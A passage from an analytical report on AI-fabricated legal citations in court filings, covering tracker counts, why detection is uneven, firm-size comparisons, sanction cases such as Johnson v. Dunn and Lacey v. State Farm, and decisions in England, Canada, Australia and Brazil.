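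Canadian counts, by contrast, rose. Courtready, a tracker co-founded by a former litigator, listed 104 Canadian decisions from 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Courtready's total had reached 284 by 4 November.

### Other lists

Most of the other trackers overlap with Charlotin's, so adding their totals would count many cases twice. He credits Courtready for some of his Canadian entries. Liu and colleagues merged his data into their collection at Princeton, which had over 1,000 filings. The barrister Lee counted 38 UK decisions in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. He treats that as a minimum and cautions that courts had not confirmed AI use in all of them. The authorities in England and Wales publish no statistics on such cases, but journalists at The Guardian found at least 25 there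 from 2026, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026).

The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of harm from AI, has a broader rule for inclusion. It records publicly documented allegations without deciding whether they are true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A fake citation that an opponent alleges but no judge mentions could qualify there but not for Charlotin's list.

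The best independent check comes from Lexis and Westlaw, the two big legal databases, which attach a warning to any opinion that discusses or cites hallucinated authorities. In early June 2026, the UNC Law Library compared the number of warnings with the number of Charlotin's US entries.

| | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
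| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three counts are nearly the same for federal courts. For state courts, Charlotin has more than twice as many cases as Westlaw, probably because many state trial court rulings never reach the commercial databases. If so, he must be missing some of those rulings too.

With two lists and the number of cases they share, one can estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists do this with animals that they catch, mark and release. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

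$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} .$$

The UNC comparison gives no figure for $m$. If 700 of Westlaw's 797 cases were also on Charlotin's list, the estimate would be 797 × 1,058 / 700, or about 1,205 US decisions, of which Charlotin had found 88%. That estimate would be too low, because the method assumes that appearing on one list makes a case no more likely to appear on the other, and notorious cases end up on both. More importantly, it would count only written decisions, and most of what is missing from the lists probably never led to one.

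### From a filing to an entry

The number of entries, $C$, is roughly a product of seven factors:

$$C = F \times a \times h \times u \times n \times w \times c .$$

$F$ is the number of filings in a given period. Each of the other factors is a share of what remains after the previous step:

- $a$: filings whose authors used AI
- $h$: those in which the AI draft contained a fabrication (or, for the whole database, any hallucination)
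- $u$: those that went to court without anyone verifying the citation and removing it
- $n$: those in which the opponent or the judge noticed
- $w$: those that a judge addressed in a written decision
- $c$: those whose decision the curator found

The total alone is not enough to estimate how many unverified fakes there were. The 1,264 entries from 2026 could come from about 2,500 unverified fakes if half ended up on the list, or from about 126,000 if 1% did. This calculation is simplified, because one entry can cover several filings.

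Filings have increased, though mainly from people without lawyers. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases. After ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 6,423 cases per quarter, up 54.7% from 4,152, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides or for the plaintiff fell slightly. The timing is consistent with AI causing the increase, but Cohen-Sasson does not claim to have shown that it did.

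The share of authors using AI has grown much faster. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which software flagged about 1% as containing AI-generated text in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Cohen-Sasson measured writing style in pro se complaints from two large case categories, excluding those on standard court forms. In that study, 13.9% of later complaints looked AI-written, after subtracting the rate at which the same test flagged complaints from before ChatGPT.

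Both figures are rough. A test of style misses people who rewrote the AI's text or used it only for research. Complaints, the filings that open a case, also usually contain less case law than briefs. The true share among lawyers may be far higher. Hicks mentions a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The share of AI drafts with a fabrication depends on the product and on how many citations it writes. Cohen-Sasson found markedly more citations in the AI-flagged complaints than in the others. The factor judges most want to reduce is $u$, the share that nobody verifies, but no one has measured it in real filings.

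### Who notices

The opponent usually finds the fake citation, and sometimes the judge does. If the defendant never appears in court, only the judge and the judge's staff can notice it. Checking citations takes time and often money. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' document system charges by the page and that commercial databases can charge up to $100 a query. So a fake is more likely to come to light if the opponent has a law firm with a Westlaw subscription than if the opponent is a tenant without a lawyer. In Canada, by contrast, a free public database covers all the courts, and a tribunal in Ontario remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

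Software could even this out somewhat. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and gave AI agents access to the web and a free case database. The agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but fewer than half of the passages it flagged were wrong. It caught most nonexistent cases but only about half of the wrong page references. Many of the false alarms occurred because real cases were missing from the free database. With cheap tools like these, people will probably notice a larger share of the fakes, and invented cases will be easier to catch than subtler errors.

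Greater awareness of the problem also raises the number of cases caught. In 2023, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases the other side had cited, but they did not suggest that a chatbot had written them. An opponent today would suspect AI immediately, and also has a financial reason to check. Bloomberg Government reports that a firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

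Lawyers also face more risk now if they fail to check their opponents' citations. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal article on judges' frustration with "non-offending counsel" as well as with the lawyers who file fake citations. According to the website TrustCitation, a California appeals court in *Noland v. Land of the Free* refused to award legal fees to the side whose opponent had filed the fakes, and noted that its lawyers had not flagged them.

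Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers from 2023 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October, a 90-fold increase. If AI use among lawyers grew as it did in the sample of complaints, it rose 18-fold over the same period. The other factors would then need to explain only a fivefold increase, and more vigilant opponents and a more active curator could account for much of it. This calculation is crude because it starts from only four cases and uses a growth figure from complaints by all kinds of filers. But it shows that the total could have risen steeply without lawyers becoming any more careless with AI drafts.

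### What never reaches a written decision

Many fake citations that somebody notices still leave no record of the fabrication. If a lawyer withdraws the brief within the 21 days that Rule 11 allows, the opponent can't file the motion for sanctions, and the judge may never learn why. A phone call between lawyers who know each other can have the same effect. A lawyer who is the only one to notice the error can file a corrected brief and describe the change as a clerical fix. If the parties settle, the court may issue no further ruling that could mention the fake.

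Lawyers who handle an error well are therefore less likely to appear in the database than those who argue, delay or lie. Judge Castel remarked that the record in *Mata* would have looked quite different after an early admission, and the same applies to the other cases listed. The database is a poor source for how lawyers typically behave once they are caught.

A judge who does rule can disregard a fake citation and decide the motion without mentioning it. Writing about the fake takes time away from the case, and Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo, Texas, is one of the busiest in the country, complained of having "scant resources to spare" for finding AI citations at all. *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, from Tennessee, is on Charlotin's list only because the judge noted the opponent's complaint about nonexistent cases before dismissing the suit for an unrelated reason.

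How a case ends also affects whether a fabricated citation is counted, because dismissals usually come with a written explanation and settlements usually don't. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged pro se complaints, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones. If lawyers' cases settle more often than those of people representing themselves, a lawyer's fabricated citation has fewer chances to appear in a ruling.

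### What the curator finds

Charlotin can add only decisions that he or a contributor finds. Courts differ in how much they publish, and searches work best in languages that the searchers read. Of the 1,600 cases in the database in June 2026, 1,116 came from the United States, according to The Straits Times, followed by Canada, Australia and Britain, whose courts also work largely in English. Other countries probably do have fewer cases, but part of the gap must come from who is doing the searching.

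Even within one database, small changes in wording can hide cases from a search. The UNC Law Library's comparison describes an alert its author had set up in Westlaw to search for the text of Westlaw's warning about hallucinated citations. When Westlaw reworded the warning, the alert stopped finding new cases, which is how he learned of the change.

Such gaps distort comparisons more than totals. Suppose two groups of lawyers each file 200 briefs containing unverified fake citations in a year. The first group faces well-funded opponents in courts that publish everything. Opponents or judges notice half of the fakes, judges address half of those in writing, and the curator finds 80% of the decisions, so 40 of the briefs (20%) are counted. For the second group, opponents or judges notice 20%, judges address 20% of those in writing, and the curator finds half of the decisions, so only 4 briefs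 (2%) are counted.

If two groups of the same size are equally careless, but fabricated citations from the first are caught ten times as often, a list of known cases might have 40 entries for the first group and 4 for the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first group is ten times as careless. The groups could be two countries, people with and without lawyers, or small and large firms. Pfefferkorn's sample of 114 cases, published by Stanford CIS, came overwhelmingly from solo and small firms, but one would have to rule out a difference in detection before calling those firms more careless.

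Dividing by the number of lawyers in each group corrects for the groups' sizes but not for the tenfold difference in detection.

### AI and missing verification in every entry

Charlotin's database includes only cases in which AI-generated errors reached a court. Every correctly classified entry therefore involves AI use and a failure to verify, so their presence in all 2,203 matters follows from the inclusion rule and isn't evidence about the cause. This is the most important limit for the question of cause, and it would remain even if Charlotin found every decision.

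In a register of house fires started by candles, every fire would involve a candle and somebody who did not put it out. The register would be enough to prove that such fires happen, and in many kinds of house. We could not use it to work out what proportion of house fires candles cause, or how dangerous it is to light one, because it would leave out all the other fires and all the candles that burned down harmlessly.

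Charlotin's list leaves out AI drafts that lawyers filed unchecked but that happened to be correct, and fakes that a careful associate deleted. It also leaves out bad citations that people produced without AI, such as the invented citation that a court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009. When Liu and colleagues ran their agent on briefs written before 2022, it found more than ten genuine citation mistakes that the human authors had missed. These were typing errors, not invented cases like *Varghese*, but they show that lawyers were filing unchecked citations before they had chatbots, and no tracker counts such cases.

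For the entries marked "Implied", the main evidence that somebody used AI is the fake citation itself. Inferring AI use this way is usually sound, because invented cases were rare before 2023 and language models produce them readily. But a lawyer who garbles a reference by hand today may end up in the database, whereas ten years ago a judge would have put the error down to sloppiness. Nobody can use these entries to test whether AI caused the error, because Charlotin included them on the assumption that it did.

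### The audit that nobody has published

Checking every citation in a random sample of court filings would show how many are fake, but no such audit appears to have been published. The two studies of complaints drew on broad samples, but they looked for AI-sounding prose and did not check whether the cited cases exist.

On its page *solving hallucinations with lois*, the legal software company Filevine describes checking 2,073 citations. It began with 1,314 potential cases and kept the 68 that lawyers had filed in federal court and whose records it could get. Its own product verified 61.8% of the citations in those filings. A court had already sanctioned or admonished the lawyer over every one of them, so the figure doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary briefs can be verified.

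Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require reports of AI-related sanctions to the administrative office of the US courts. This would produce a nearly complete list of sanctions, but it would omit fabricated citations that nobody noticed or that judges chose to overlook.

A university or a large legal publisher could audit a random sample of filings. If one filing in 200 contained a fake, a sample of 2,000 would turn up about ten. Allowing only for chance, that result would place the true rate between roughly one in 400 and one in 110, which is imprecise but far better than what we have now. At 20 citations per filing and a minute to confirm that each case exists, the work would take about 670 hours. Automated checkers could shorten it, but a person would have to review whatever they flagged. Liu and colleagues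 planted errors in half of their brief excerpts. If fakes are much rarer than that in the filings being checked, most of the flags would be false.

To learn about causes, the auditors would also need to check a sample from before ChatGPT in the same way. The difference in the rate of fabricated citations between the two samples would be the first direct estimate of how much the arrival of language models changed that rate.

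## Solo practices and large firms compared

Small firms account for most of the known cases in the United States. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, read the court orders for the American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers, identified who had filed the bad citations, and looked up the size of each firm. Her 114 cases involved 129 firms or offices, because lawyers from two firms sometimes shared the blame. Solo practitioners made up 50.4% of the 129, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan had more than 1,000 lawyers.

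Before concluding that small firms are more careless, one has to ask how many American lawyers work in them.

### How many lawyers work in firms of each size

If every lawyer were equally likely to file a fabricated citation, each firm size's share of the cases would match its share of lawyers. The comparison uses lawyers rather than firms because a firm with 1,000 lawyers has 1,000 people who could make the mistake. The American Bar Foundation's *Lawyer Statistical Report* for 2005 is old, but it allows a rough check.

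| Firm size | Firms in Pfefferkorn's sample | Share of sample | Share of lawyers in private practice, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50.4% | 49% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% | 26% to 32% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% | 4% to 10% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% | 16% |

The table leaves out two government offices. Two rows give a range because the Foundation used a band of 21 to 50 lawyers.

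Solo practitioners appear about as often as their numbers predict, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers somewhat more often. Firms with more than 100 lawyers appear only about a third as often as expected, with 7 in the sample instead of about 20. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. Repeat offenders explain a little of the difference. Five lawyers, all in solo or small practices, account for 12 of the 114 cases, and one of them was involved in four within 30 days.

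Litigation volume could explain much more. A lawyer at a large firm who negotiates mergers may never file a brief, while a solo family lawyer may file one every week. If lawyers at large firms each filed a third as many briefs as other lawyers, the gap would disappear. AI use also matters because only a brief drafted or researched with AI can contain an AI-generated fake. If large firms used AI for a greater share of their briefs, their seven cases would be a better record than the table suggests. The right denominator is the number of AI-assisted briefs from firms of each size, which nobody seems to have counted. Large firms' errors may also be less likely to reach a written decision.

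Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the bad citations in 64 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15 were matters, such as bankruptcies, without two clear sides. Most lawsuits have both a plaintiff and a defendant, so unequal numbers of lawyers probably explain less of this difference. Firm size may again explain part of it, if plaintiffs hire small firms more often than defendants do.

Among the few cases that identified a tool, ChatGPT appeared far more often than Claude (five cases) or Microsoft Copilot (four). Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small or solo practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That describes the list fairly, but we can't infer from it which lawyers run the greatest risk when they use AI.

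Nobody appears to have repeated her count for 2026, although Vaquill's October 2026 total of US entries involving lawyers was about five times her sample. For large firms, the best evidence is what they and the judges wrote about individual cases.

### A firm with Westlaw and its own AI tool

Schwartz used ChatGPT at a firm that lacked proper access to federal cases. In February 2025, a judge questioned a filing from Morgan & Morgan, a plaintiffs' firm that ranked 42nd in the United States by headcount, according to LawNext (2025). The legal writer David Lat observed that lawyers at one of the country's largest firms should not have the excuse of poor access to cases.

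In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a product liability suit in Wyoming, lead lawyer Rudwin Ayala asked the judge to keep certain evidence out of the trial and cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. According to the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), he uploaded his draft to MX2.law, his firm's in-house AI tool, and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (motions to exclude evidence). He told the court that he had never used AI this way before. His other filings in the suit appeared to cite real cases, many with Westlaw numbers, so Judge Rankin inferred that he could have used Westlaw.

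The motions also carried the signatures of T. Michael Morgan, who headed the firm's product liability group, and Taly Goody, the local counsel. Neither had received a copy before Ayala filed them. Rankin thought a reader could have spotted the fakes without looking anything up, because they had no pincites and gave only a year where a Westlaw citation needs a full date. Walmart's side raised the possibility of AI a week after the filing, but the plaintiffs' lawyers seem not to have discovered the mistake until Rankin issued an order to show cause eight days later.

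They then withdrew the motions, admitted what had happened and paid the other side's costs. Rankin removed Ayala from the case, fined him $3,000, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each.

### Fakes that senior lawyers added

Law firms generally have senior lawyers review junior lawyers' work. At several large firms, a senior lawyer added fabricated citations to a filing, and nobody thought it was their job to check that lawyer's additions.

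The clearest example is *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's suit in which the firm Butler Snow defended a former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, William Cranford drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added them without looking them up. Five citations were false. According to the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), Cranford checked the additions for typos and grammatical errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court he did not typically check citations his supervisors had added.

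The head of the group, William Lunsford, also had his name on both motions. He had not read the first, and he scanned and approved the second within about fifteen minutes, paying little attention to the case law because Reeves had already reviewed the draft. The prisoner's lawyers discovered the fake citations. Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded all three men, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She considered fines inadequate, reasoning that there would be fewer earlier cases if fines worked.

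*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, involved K&L Gates and a smaller firm, Ellis George. Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, prepared an outline using CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini, and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. The K&L Gates associate who wrote the brief verified the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but assumed that Copeland's were already checked. A K&L Gates partner gave high-level comments and assumed that Ellis George would check the citations before filing, but nobody did.

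About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Copeland could not say whether the errors came from a research tool or from his own note-taking. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge handling the dispute for the court, told the lawyers he could not confirm two of the authorities. They fixed those two but returned a brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors, and they did not tell him that AI was involved.

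In his order for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle". He threw out the briefs, refused the client's requests for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but did not sanction the individual lawyers. He admitted that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, enough to look up the cases, and that he had nearly included them in his own order.

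In December 2025, an Illinois court dealt with a firm of roughly 440 lawyers in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial brief. She told the judge that she knew AI could hallucinate but did not understand that it could make up case law. She also said she had known that other partners would review her work, and she was counting on them to catch mistakes. They did review it, but the lead lawyer did not regard checking cases as part of his final review.

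The lead lawyer told the court that only one of the brief's 58 cases was a problem. The plaintiffs then identified fourteen places where the brief misrepresented the cases it cited, including nonexistent quotations and made-up holdings. Another court had already sanctioned the same partner over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations. The Illinois judge ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner $10,000, and wrote that the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose all the errors.

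### A real article under an invented title

The error at Latham & Watkins was different because the lawyers had done real research and checked the result. The firm was defending Anthropic against music publishers who objected to its use of song lyrics to train Claude. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, had submitted a sworn declaration on how large a sample of Claude's records the two sides should examine. Latham's team found an article in *The American Statistician* that supported her. Ivana Dukanovic, an associate at the firm, explained in a declaration excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy that she gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation.

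Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but a false title and false authors. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the citation, which credits Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". Fortune (2025) reports that the volume and page numbers were also correct. Latham's manual citation check missed the false names and some other wording changes Claude had made. A checker who followed the link would have reached a real article on the right subject, and would have noticed the error only by comparing the title and authors.

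The publishers' lawyer accused Chen at a hearing of citing a study that did not exist. Her side's lawyer looked at the citation there and suggested that the study might be real but listed with the wrong authors, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* He was right, though the title was also wrong. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) objected to calling the error "an honest citation mistake", since Claude had made up the title and authors. Both descriptions are accurate, since the research itself was real. The magistrate judge struck part of Chen's declaration and said that the error undermined its overall credibility, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports.

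The case shows that a firm can do the research properly, use AI only for formatting, and still submit a hallucination to the court. The article is not a legal authority, so the error was not a fabricated legal citation in the strict sense. Pfefferkorn's sample omits the case because Charlotin had classified it under experts.

### Large firms in 2026

Errors at large firms continued after another year of publicity. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed several authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell is among the most profitable law firms in the world, with profits of around £5 million per equity partner, according to Legal Cheek.

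Andrew Dietderich, who helps lead the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge and submitted a corrected motion. The firm did not name the lawyers responsible or the tool, though Futurism cites a Financial Times report that the firm had a company licence for ChatGPT. Futurism also reports that a judge let two lawyers at another large firm, Cozen O'Connor, choose between sanctions and writing to their law school deans to explain their AI errors.

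In July, Richards, Layton & Finger apologised to the Delaware Court of Chancery for AI errors in a filing and asked it not to impose sanctions, as Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports.

### What the policies required

Most of these firms had told their lawyers about the danger in advance.

| Firm | Rule or training before the filing | What happened | Penalty for the firm |
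|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan & Morgan | Training when the AI tool was introduced | Ayala used the tool to add cases and did not check them | None |
| K&L Gates | Legal AI tools blocked for lawyers without training | AI research arrived by email from Ellis George | $31,100, shared with Ellis George |
| Butler Snow | Written permission to use chatbots for research, and full checks of the results | Reeves did not ask permission or check | None |
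| Illinois firm | "Meticulous" review of AI output | A partner did not verify what ChatGPT wrote | $50,000 |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Training, and verification of AI output | The firm says its policies "were not followed" | None reported in April 2026 |

Butler Snow's policy dates from June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions. In the email announcing it, the firm warned that a language model's output could look perfectly researched while being "wholly inaccurate". Lunsford, who was responsible for granting permission in his group, had never received a request. Without some other check, he could not tell whether his lawyers were avoiding ChatGPT or using it without asking. The firm also let individual lawyers decide whose names went on a filing. After the hearing order, its general counsel acknowledged that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even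 if the text comes from someone senior.

K&L Gates had the strictest rule, and its lawyers apparently followed it. But blocking the software on a firm's own computers doesn't keep out fabricated citations in a document from another firm. The rule would have helped only if it had also required the associate to check citations he received from others.

At Morgan & Morgan, the training came in November 2024, about two months before the motions. *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (Morgan, 2025) described Ayala as a lawyer with 15 years' experience who had mistakenly thought the tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs. The firm later added a box that lawyers must click at the start of each session to acknowledge the tool's limits, but clicking it doesn't show that anyone has opened the cases.

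The Illinois firm had once required approval from management and the IT department before anyone used AI in a brief, but by the time of the *Jordan* filing it required only careful review. Requiring approval might have alerted the other partners that ChatGPT was involved, although Butler Snow's experience suggests that a lawyer in a hurry may not ask for it. Lawyers at both firms, including the Illinois partner who used ChatGPT, had published articles about the dangers of AI.

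### Policies as evidence of diligence

A written policy is good evidence that a firm knew about the risk and warned its lawyers, but weak evidence that the lawyers verified their citations. Judges have still given policies some weight when deciding whether to punish the firm as well as the lawyer.

Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Rankin could have asked Morgan & Morgan to explain why he should not sanction it, but chose not to because the firm had trained its lawyers not to use the tool as Ayala did and had since added safeguards. Manasco could not apply Rule 11 to Butler Snow because the rule excludes the kind of motion involved. She had to rely on the court's inherent power, which allows sanctions only for bad faith or something close to it. She found that the firm had acted reasonably, but it could have avoided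 sanctions under that standard even with mediocre precautions.

Artigliere (2025), a retired judge, points out in *When AI Policies Fail* that Butler Snow had received more than $40 million from its client since 2020 and had written AI policies, yet its partners filed fabricated citations two years after *Mata*. This is a strong argument against relying on policies alone. It doesn't show how often policies work, though, because a firm whose policy stops every fake citation before filing never appears in the database.

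Butler Snow's review of its past filings was better evidence of diligence than its policy. The firm paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the filings the lawyers involved had made since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. A team of 28 lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated authorities and no real ones that were irrelevant to the point cited. Butler Snow also checked the same court files itself and found no further apparent hallucinations.

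Two bad motions against about 330 filings is a rate of roughly one in 165. This may be the closest thing to a public audit of ordinary filings. It covers only one group of lawyers, whom Butler Snow investigated because of the two motions, so the rate doesn't apply to large firms in general. But it supports the firm's claim that the misconduct was isolated, and it shows that even rare errors in a team's work can lead to public sanctions.

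### How much protection size gives

Poor access to legal research can't explain these cases, though it may have contributed to *Mata*. Manasco noted that the Butler Snow lawyers had regular access to "gold-standard legal research databases". In *Lacey*, Copeland used two Westlaw products as well as Gemini, and the K&L Gates associate had Westlaw open for his own research. The large firms weren't short of people either. Several lawyers were on the brief in *Lacey*, *Johnson* and *Jordan*, so each lawyer had a reason to think that a colleague had checked the citations.

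Size may still reduce the risk. Training, better software or staff who check citations could explain some of the large firms' low share of Pfefferkorn's sample, but the cases don't let us separate those benefits from the effect of filing fewer briefs per lawyer. They do show that a large firm's resources don't go toward verifying the final text unless the firm assigns somebody to do it. The skipped checks would often have taken little work. In *Johnson*, Manasco wrote that even a spot check would have exposed the problem, and Cranford had only five suspect citations to look up across the two motions.

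## Other countries, judges, prosecutors and people without lawyers

The American firms compared so far all have clients, fees to earn and somebody in charge. Any of these could contribute to fabricated citations, and comparing the firms can't rule them out. But people with no clients or fees make the same errors, and so do people in countries where looking up a case is free. A factor missing from any of these examples isn't necessary for the error, though it may still contribute at a law firm.

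### Counts by country

Charlotin's database had 1,600 entries from 35 countries in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. The American share had hardly changed by October, going from 70% to 68%, when Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries out of 2,184.

| Country | Entries, June 2026 | Entries per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,116 | 3.3 |
| Canada | 173 | 4.2 |
| Australia | 74 | 2.7 |
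| Britain | 59 | 0.9 |

The last column uses rounded populations of 340, 41, 27 and 69 million. Relative to population, Canada has more cases than the United States. National trackers give different figures. Courtready listed 284 Canadian decisions in November, or about seven per million people. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 entries in October, or about 1.4 per million, but it is broader than Charlotin's list and includes suspected and disputed errors.

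These figures seem to depend heavily on what courts publish, so they don't rank countries by carelessness. In Lee's breakdown, the Employment Tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal and the Upper Tribunal account for 61% of entries. The County Court, which handles most civil claims in England and Wales but publishes few of its judgments, accounts for 5%.

### England: a charity, and a client who did the research

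The leading English decision, the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025), dealt with two unrelated cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. The reference number she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a decision about a charity's business rates.

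Forey denied using AI for her research and said the cases came from a list she had kept but since deleted on a senior colleague's advice. The judges thought that either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, but they decided against contempt proceedings, partly because of unresolved questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

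Ayinde's solicitors, Haringey Law Centre, were a charity with little public funding and many cases. The centre did not normally check the citations of the barristers it hired. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases, the centre sent a reply drafted by Forey that called the errors "cosmetic". Profit is an unlikely explanation for the false citations. Overwork, weak supervision and the use of a chatbot are all possible, though nobody proved that a chatbot was used.

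In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He had no professional training and no billing target, and he did legal research himself using public AI tools and search engines. His solicitor, who had the training and a duty to check the results, copied them into a witness statement without checking. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases. One of the fakes was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

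The judges wrote that freely available chatbots "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". A tax tribunal had recommended telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure, but the judges thought this did not materially reduce the risk. They considered checking the output against an authoritative source to be the critical safeguard. Chen and colleagues' experiment partly supports them, since a similar instruction made some models guess less often but did not improve any model's accuracy.

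Professional bodies had published plenty of warnings, and the judges concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. They also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and said courts would ask in future whether they had done so. The judgment mentions a barrister who went to prison for 12 months, well before chatbots, for deliberately getting somebody else to put a fake authority before a court. Fabrication was possible without AI, but in that case it required a plan to deceive.

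### Canada, where checking costs nothing

In *Ko v. Li*, heard in Ontario in May 2025, the lawyer Jisuh Lee included hyperlinks to her cases in her written argument. The links did not lead to the cases, and the judge could not find them on CanLII, a free website of Canadian court and tribunal decisions, according to the excerpts in *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026), a digest from the American College of Trial Lawyers. Lee at first implied that her staff were involved. Months later she admitted that she had written the document alone with ChatGPT and had not verified the citations.

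The price of legal databases can't explain that failure, because clicking on her own links would have exposed it. Price also can't explain such failures in England, where the National Archives publishes judgments for free. The High Court held that a lack of subscriptions would give Forey no more than "marginal mitigation".

Cost may still affect whether someone turns to a chatbot in the first place. CanLII returns decisions for the user to read, while a chatbot writes the argument, so someone who can't afford a lawyer or a commercial research service has a reason to prefer the chatbot. But the chatbot may not be able to search a database that people can use for free. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) says that most public AI tools don't search legal databases, either because they have no access or because the databases block them.

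Free access to cases on CanLII makes it easier for lawyers to remove fake citations before filing and for judges to find them afterwards. Because the total doesn't separate these two effects, Canada's high count also doesn't show that free access is useless as a safeguard.

Canadian courts have become less willing to accept excuses. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), the first known Canadian case of its kind involving a lawyer, the judge accepted that the lawyer had been naive about the risks of ChatGPT. The judge declined to order special costs but made her pay for the extra work she had caused. In *Reddy v. Saroya* (2025), the Alberta Court of Appeal was stricter with Christopher Souster, a lawyer who had apparently not used a language model himself. *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible* (Mach, 2025) reports that Souster had banned generative AI at his firm. He hired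 an outside contractor to write an appeal brief, and the contractor may have lied to him about not using a language model.

Souster said he had been ill and busy, among other reasons, according to the law firm McKercher. The court replied that lawyers must plan time for verification, "especially during busy times". It later ordered him to pay C$17,550, according to Practice Source's *Canada*. His ban failed much as K&L Gates's block on untrained users had, because the text came from outside the firm.

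In Canada, too, using a product built for lawyers did not guarantee real citations. In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration lawyer used Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration practitioners, and the court found that the tool had invented two cases, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

### Australia, Brazil and Quebec

An Australian judge suspected the use of ChatGPT in *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* in May 2023, before the penalty in *Mata*. Nash, who had no lawyer, was appealing in Western Australia and wanted to move criminal proceedings to a court in another state. Charlotin records that the appeal court found it had no power to do this and that the authorities Nash cited were fictitious. No real case could have supported his request, so a chatbot would have been especially likely to invent one. But the court said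 only that Nash had "perhaps" had help from an AI program and made no finding about the cause.

Brazil's electoral court, the first civil-law court on Charlotin's list, fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for filing a ChatGPT "fable". It treated the filing as bad-faith litigation and said the procedure he used did not exist in electoral cases. The case involved no fake citation, so it is weak evidence about why lawyers cite fake law.

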